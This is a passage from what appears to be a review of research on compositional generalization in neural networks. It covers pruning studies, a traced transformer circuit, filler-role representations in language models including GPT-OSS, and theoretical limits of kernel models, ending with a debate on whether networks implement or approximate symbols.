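|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and touching | inside | no | no | |
| | touching | no | yes | |
| Inside and number | inside | yes | no | |
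| | number | yes | no | |
| Touching and number | touching | yes | yes | |
| | number | no | no | |
| Subject and verb | subject | | | yes |
| | verb | | | no |
| Noun and pronoun | noun | | | yes |
| | pronoun | | | yes |

The effect was significant in 8 of 16 cases. In the other cases, the test could easily have missed a real effect because it used only three trained networks of each kind per task. The networks may also have spread a condition across many weights. Lepori and colleagues suggest this for the number of shapes in the "touching and number" task, where ResNet50 seemed to keep only "touching" in a small, separate group of weights.

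A control experiment shows why the removal step is necessary. The researchers also found subnetworks that handled one condition and not the other in untrained networks with random weights, so a subnetwork's ability may come from the search rather than from training. Removing these subnetworks did not produce the pattern expected of separate parts. In the random ResNet50s, it reduced accuracy to chance on every task. The three "no" results for the trained ResNet50s did not differ significantly from the results for random networks.

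A clear effect shows that a network has divided up a task, but not that it follows a rule for each part. In the sentence tasks, the noun that mattered was always the second word, so a network could correctly judge whether the subject was singular just by checking that word. This would not work for "Today the senator smiles", where the subject noun is the third word. Lepori and colleagues recognise this possibility and make no claim about how a network carries out each part.

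The study also did not withhold any combinations, so it did not test whether networks with separate parts generalise better. According to Lepori and colleagues, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had earlier found that subnetworks that could solve one portion of SCAN often failed on others. That gives some reason to doubt that separate parts help, but Csordás and colleagues did not look for a subnetwork that performs a single operation, such as repeating an action.

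### Tracing a circuit step by step

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced a small transformer's whole process from question to answer. The network has two encoder layers and two decoder layers. They trained it on a task like Lake and Baroni's invented language, in which the symbols get new meanings in every episode. After training on 10,000 episodes, it scored 98% on 2,000 new ones.

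Suppose that an episode contains these examples:

A = red; B = blue; D = pink  
A S D = pink red

The last example shows that S reverses the order of the symbols on either side of it. The question is "B S A", so the answer is red, then blue. The network finds it using attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another:

1. A head copies the position of each symbol in the question to the same symbol in the examples. A is now labelled "third" and B "first".
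2. Another head copies these labels from the symbols to their colours, so red is labelled "third" and blue "first".
3. Two heads work out where each colour in the function's example came from. Pink came from D, the third item in "A S D", and red came from A, the first.
4. To write the first colour of the answer, a decoder head goes to the first colour in the function's example, pink, and copies its position, "third".
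5. The final head looks for the colour that step 2 labelled "third", finds red and writes it.

The decoder then returns to step 4 for the second colour. The second colour in the function's example came from the first item, so the final head attends to the colour labelled "first" and outputs blue.

Tang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For the first three colours of an answer, the final head gave most attention to the correct next colour more than 90% of the time. Two other heads partly took over for later colours. To test the earlier steps, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with its average, which removes any information specific to the episode.

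| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the head for step 1 and a similar one | The information about positions in the question no longer reaches the head for step 2 |
| Remove the head for step 2 and a similar one | The final head loses clear information about which colour has which position |
| Keep only the two heads for step 3 in the encoder | The decoder still receives the positions from the function's example |
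| Remove either head for step 3 | These positions become unclear |
| Remove the head for step 4 and two similar ones | These positions no longer reach the final head |
| Swap the positions of A and B in step 1 | The final head's attention moves from red to blue |

The swap is the most convincing of these tests because the proposed circuit predicts this particular change in attention, whereas damage to a network could disrupt its attention in many ways. But the tests mostly measured information inside the network and the attention of one head, not the final answers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests did not completely change which colours the network wrote, because several heads do similar work.

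This is the most rule-like mechanism in these studies. It refers to "whatever is in third place", much as a rule refers to a variable, so it works the same way whether the third symbol is A or D and whether its colour is red or pink. It does not depend on how closely an episode resembles those in training.

The 98% score alone is weaker evidence because most of the functions in the test had probably appeared in training. The network never had to produce more than five colours, so a function that arranges two symbols can take only 62 forms (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). Each of the 10,000 training episodes contained two to four functions, so nearly every form must have occurred many times. The test episodes were new mainly in how they combined these forms with symbols and colours.

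The circuit reads a function's pattern from the example one colour at a time, so it should also work on patterns that were not in its training data. Researchers could check this by withholding some of the 62 forms from training.

The circuit may not work for longer answers. To write a sixth colour, the head for step 4 would have to move to the sixth colour in the example, which it never had to do in training. Transformers trained on SCAN had trouble with unfamiliar positions, and the network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested could not learn to repeat a colour nine times. The circuit also has no step for applying one function to the result of another, so it cannot explain how Lake and Baroni's network answered questions like "zup fep kiki lug", where "kiki" has to move all three circles that "fep" produces.

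## When internal structure and behaviour disagree

The best evidence of rule-like structure so far comes from small networks that do well on their tasks, but networks that fail on new combinations may also have such structure. In a study published in August 2026, McCoy and colleagues found representations built from fillers and roles in every kind of network they examined, including seven large language models, although networks of these kinds have often failed compositional tests.

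### Full stops in seven language models

Each layer of a language model produces one vector per token rather than one for the whole sentence, and each vector can carry information only about its own token and the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues therefore used the full stop's vector, the first that could represent the whole sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. The decoder always reconstructed simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet" correctly. It usually got more than 85% of noun lists and over half of the more complicated sentences exactly right.

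They then replaced the real vectors with ones built by the filler-role formula. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoder still made no errors on simple sentences for any of the seven models. For lists, roles based on a word's position from both ends worked about as well as the real vectors. Roles based on the preceding word worked much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 positions. Position also worked better than grammatical role for the complicated sentences, so a full stop seems to store mainly the order of the words.

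A new decoder read these vectors, so the results do not show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested this in one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has about 20 billion weights. They gave it arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammatical tasks, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They replaced the vectors of every token that differed between problems, in all 25 layers, and had GPT-OSS generate its answer from the replacements.

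GPT-OSS normally gets 76% of the syllogisms right and at least 94% on the other tasks. With the replacements, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and each token's vector had to include the earlier words as well as its own. The researchers wrote these roles themselves, using their knowledge of each task, and the Python task alone needed 3,771 roles.

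### Editing one part of a problem

McCoy and colleagues next edited single filler-role products in GPT-OSS, as Soulos and colleagues had done in a small SCAN network. In GPT-OSS, they also had to edit the traces that a word leaves in the vectors of later tokens. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each.

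| Edit | Share of edits with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
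| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

Most of the edits in the table did better than the average, so some of the others must have worked considerably less well.

Editing only the word's own vector worked nearly as well for replacing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word's own token and to spread structural information over many tokens.

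Moving an adjective might change only its place in the word order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, the edit moves "popular" from fifth to eighth place, next to "librarian". But "librarian" is the object of the first sentence, while in the second it is part of a phrase that modifies the object. If the edits affected only word order, each should also work in the other sentence. When the task was to change the tense, each edit always worked in its own sentence and never in the other. With relative clauses, the edits sometimes worked in the other sentence too. In the worst case, the wrong edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the right ones.

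### Combinations withheld from the analysis

A network could pass these tests by storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated units. McCoy and colleagues checked for this as they had with the letter networks, by withholding some filler-role pairs from the formula but not from the network itself. The language models' training data almost certainly included ordinary nouns in every position, so the test again concerns only how the models represent familiar combinations.

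Suppose that the researchers fit the formula without any list that has A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and then test it on A M C D Q W. The formula has learned how the network represents M, Q and W in their places. If the network treats every pair as a separate unit, nothing indicates how it represents the other three. The best strategy is to put A, C and D into the three empty places at random:

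number of arrangements = 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6  
chance of the right one = 1/3! = 1/6, or about 17%

With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!. For one pair, only one place is left, so the chance is 100%. It falls to 50% for two pairs and less than 1% for five, so only inputs with several withheld pairs are informative.

On such inputs, the formula did far better than chance for all seven language models, apart from the first layer in some cases. For GPT-OSS, it did so on every task except arithmetic.

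McCoy and colleagues checked the method on two networks with built-in structure. One combined fillers with roles, and the other used a random, unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. Both learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy, and the formula worked well for both when no pairs were withheld. When pairs were withheld, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second, so a good fit on familiar pairs is no evidence that a network builds them from shared parts.

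The researchers had to keep the formula from memorising pairs. For Gemma, Llama and OLMo, its accuracy with five withheld pairs was 0% until they added a penalty for using many dimensions, which raised it to between 86% and 90%. They set the penalty's strength using a different set of withheld pairs. The penalty probably did not create the regularity, since the formula still failed on the network with unrelated vectors.

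### Structured representations beside failed tests

Networks trained on COGS often failed when "hedgehog" first appeared as an object. A network with one vector for "hedgehog" and another for the object role should be able to handle this case by combining them. McCoy and colleagues ask how networks can have such reusable parts and still fail on new combinations.

They tentatively suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for the combinations it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Its vectors are known for a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". With made-up numbers:

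king (5, 1) − man (2, 1) + woman (2, 3) = (5, 3)

After training, the vector for "queen" would be close to (5, 3). But word2vec is a table with an independent entry for each word. If the training text never contained "queen", its entry would keep its random starting value, perhaps (−1, 4), and the arithmetic would fail. All the words that occurred in the text would still show the regular pattern, so someone who examined only those would conclude that the system is compositional.

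The SCAN results give this idea some support. Lake and Baroni's network failed on "jump" and did not represent it like the other verbs. In Patel and colleagues' networks, which passed, the representations of "jump" and the other verbs moved closer together.

The idea is less convincing for "around right", because the network had trained on both words in many other commands. A lookup table also cannot build "queen" from its parts, whereas a transformer uses the same weights for "hedgehog" wherever it occurs. McCoy and colleagues present the example only as possible in principle.

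No network in their study both has compositional internal structure and fails on new combinations. The letter networks and GPT-OSS did well on the tasks analysed, and the failures come from other networks in other studies. Researchers could test the disagreement directly by withholding a combination from both the network and the formula. For example, they could train a network on COGS, let it fail on "hedgehog" as an object, and then replace its vector for that phrase with the one the formula predicts. If the network then answered correctly, the fault would lie in how it had built the representation; if not, it would lie in how later parts of the network use it.

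### A passed test without compositional features

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) describe the opposite mismatch in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*. Their network handles new combinations perfectly but, in their view, has not learned compositional features. Each picture in their Translate task contains a red or blue object of one of two shapes, which the network has to move six pixels left or up. Shape, colour and direction give eight combinations, and they trained the network on four and tested it on the others.

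A transformer got about 40% of the pictures exactly right for three of the new combinations. For the fourth, which differs from every training combination in at least two respects, it got none right. The researchers' own network scored 100% on all four. Its last layer can only copy whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits moving an object left or up. The same design generalised poorly when the task was to rotate the object.

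The copying layer also let Dimitriadis and Samothrakis see where each pixel came from. The network moved the object's pixels correctly, but it moved the background too. A network that had picked out the object would have left the background in place. They concluded that the high score came from the bias they had built in.

The evidence is also compatible with the network having a general rule for the action and no representation of objects, because "move everything six pixels left" applies to any shape and colour. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis inspected only the last layer, and earlier layers may have distinguished the object from its background. The case does show that a perfect score on one set of new combinations may depend on a bias that fails on the next task.

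A test can also be too easy to reveal whether a network separates the parts. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models and varied how much each test picture had in common with the nearest training picture. A model that treats "small cube" as one unit and colour as another can recognise a small blue cube if training included small cubes of other colours, but not if "small cube" is new. On two of the six datasets, most models were almost perfect when they could rely on such larger units and had trouble when they could not.

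### When structured representations are enough

Theoretical work helps to explain how a network can have the right parts and still fail. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which answer by comparing a new input with all the training inputs and weighting each by its similarity. These models are related to the exemplar models in earlier experiments. Neural networks behave much like kernel models when training hardly changes their internal representations.

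Lippl and Stachenfeld gave these models ideal representations, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They proved that, for inputs with two parts a and b, the output must have this form:

combination met in training: f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)  
new combination: f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

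The last term in the first line lets the model memorise any training pair. For a new pair, the model can only add up one value for each part. When an input has more than two parts, the model can also use any smaller combination of them that occurred in training.

Some tasks are therefore out of reach. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model should answer 1 for a pair from the same group and −1 for any other pair. If the following four pairs are new, it needs:

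f₁(A) + f₂(C) = 1 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) = 1  
f₁(A) + f₂(F) = −1 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) = −1

Adding the two equations in the first line gives 2 on the right, and adding those in the second gives −2. The four terms on the left are the same in both cases, so no values can satisfy all the equations. The model cannot infer from A = B and B = C that A = C, however well its representations separate the items.

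Even when adding is the right solution, the model may not find it. In one task, symbols stand for the numbers from −4 to 4 and the model has to add two of them. Part of what it learns goes into the term for the whole pair, which does not carry over to new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Its answers to new pairs shrink by a factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is how many of the numbers occur with every other number in training, and S is how strongly the representation encodes each part on its own. If S is 0.4 and training includes only pairs containing 0, then p is 1 and m is 0.67, so the model answers 3.3 for 3 + 2. If training also includes every pair with 1 or −1, the answer rises to 4.3.

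A second problem is that models can learn a shortcut. In another task, each input has two features and a signal indicating which feature determines the category. The hardest version withholds all inputs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining data, the signal alone predicts the category two thirds of the time. A model that relies on the signal alone gets every withheld input wrong, and whether it does so depends on small differences in its design.

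Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in three kinds of image network, including transformers. The networks' answers to new sums were too small, and they did worse than chance on the hardest version of the second task. The theory covers only models with fixed representations, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models.

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw a blurred spot at a given position. The horizontal and vertical coordinates were perfectly separated from the start, each supplied by its own units. Training included every value of each coordinate but no spot in the centre of the picture. When asked for a spot there, the network drew several, roughly by overlaying training pictures that shared one coordinate with the target.

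The later layers had mixed the two coordinates, so the network relied on remembered examples. It generalised much better when Liang and colleagues forced it to turn each coordinate into a separate picture, either by changing the network's design or by training it on specially chosen data.

Ordinary training may not favour a compositional solution even when one is available. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a family of simple linear networks. In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, and each has its own label. A network that used only the three features could learn the regular part of the task from as few as three objects, while one that used the labels would need all eight. Networks without separate modules always learned a mixture of the two solutions. Networks with modules learned the compositional solution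 only if the modules perfectly separated the features from the labels.

Separating attributes within a network does help in practice. On one of Camposampiero and colleagues' datasets, replacing a standard network with one that has a separate subnetwork for each attribute raised accuracy on new combinations from 11.3% to 76.1%. On another, the same change raised accuracy only from 24.7% to 54.0%.

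*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a vision model can generalise to unseen combinations only if it represents different attributes along separate directions at right angles to each other. This is compatible with the failures above, because a model could meet this condition and still fail to generalise.

### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

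The next table lists the explanations that survive each combination of results.

| | Structure found | No structure found |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | A general operation on shared parts; comparison by similarity between structured representations | A bias that suits the task; remembered examples; larger units that the split left intact; structure of a kind nobody looked for |
| Test failed | Structure only for trained combinations; good structure that later layers mix up or ignore; a shortcut in the training data; a separate obstacle, such as output length | Remembered examples or whole combinations; structure that the analysis missed |

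A network can pass the test and have the structure without following a rule, because it can also use similarity to process structured representations. For instance, an exemplar model best predicted GPT-J's choice between -ity and -ness. GPT-J could represent each letter of "pepulative" by filler and role and still choose the ending by comparing the whole word with "manipulative". McCoy and colleagues studied how networks represent information, not how they process it, so their findings do not show whether a network uses a rule or analogy. Determining that requires tracing the operation itself, as Tang and colleagues did in their small transformer.

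If a model passes a test but has no visible compositional structure inside, it needs a harder test. New tasks can reveal a built-in bias, as rotation did, and a split that also withholds smaller combinations from training can reveal that the model relies on larger units, such as pairs. For example, the network with a random vector for every pair copied new lists almost perfectly because it had seen all their pairs in training.

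A search that finds no structure in a network may have missed it. Soulos and colleagues, for example, could reliably reproduce their SCAN network's behaviour only with roles that a second network had learned. If they had tried only the obvious roles, they would have wrongly concluded that the network had no structure.

The hardest case to interpret is a network that has structured representations but still fails, since the fault may lie in the representation, in how the network later uses it, or in the training data. Substituting a corrected representation, as in the COGS experiment proposed above, would distinguish between the first two. Without such an experiment, structure found on familiar inputs should not count as evidence that the network can generalise. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, notes how hard it is to connect properties of representations to behaviour,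 and cites a setting in which no existing internal measure predicted what models did.

A well-controlled test therefore settles whether a network can handle a new combination, and no internal finding can overturn a consistent failure. But the test score is compatible with too many explanations of how the network succeeds, so interventions on its internal states are stronger evidence on that question.

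### Do networks replace, implement or approximate symbols?

McCoy and colleagues relate their results to three positions on symbols. Eliminativists, such as Rumelhart and McClelland, hold that networks can replace symbols in theories of the mind, and that symbolic descriptions are at best rough summaries. Implementationalists, among whom McCoy and colleagues count Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it implements one. Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, is the view that networks come close to symbol systems without fully becoming them.

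The edits to GPT-OSS are a problem for eliminativists. If a symbolic description were only a rough summary of the model, researchers would not normally be able to use it to move a clause from one noun to another and predict the new answer. An eliminativist can reply that a short symbolic program could solve every task in the study, and that the researchers chose the roles. Much of ordinary language is less regular than these tasks, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine such cases. They also note that the structure may emerge only because people, who use symbols, produced the training data.

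The main difficulty for implementationalists is that some networks fail on new combinations. A symbol system that has "hedgehog" and can put nouns in the object role can use "hedgehog" as an object without further training. Implementationalists could answer that, so far, only the networks that succeed have become symbol systems. That answer would need evidence from the same networks, which the August study does not provide.

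McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, partly because their edits worked about 90% of the time, whereas an exact symbol system should always respond correctly. They also found that the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complicated sentences from the real full-stop vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the formula's vectors, although it had never trained on the formula's vectors. They infer that the real vectors closely approximate a structure that the formula expresses exactly.

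The second result has another possible explanation. A full stop's vector probably also holds information for predicting the next word, which the decoder does not need. The formula leaves that information out, so it could make decoding easier even if the underlying structure were already exact. An implementationalist could accept the result under this explanation.

Limitivism is also hard to test as it stands, because McCoy and colleagues do not commit to what the limit is. They mention candidates including more training, larger networks and less noise. If size is what matters, edits should work more reliably in larger models of the same family. They made these edits to problems in only one language model, and analysing it took more than 3,000 hours of processor time.
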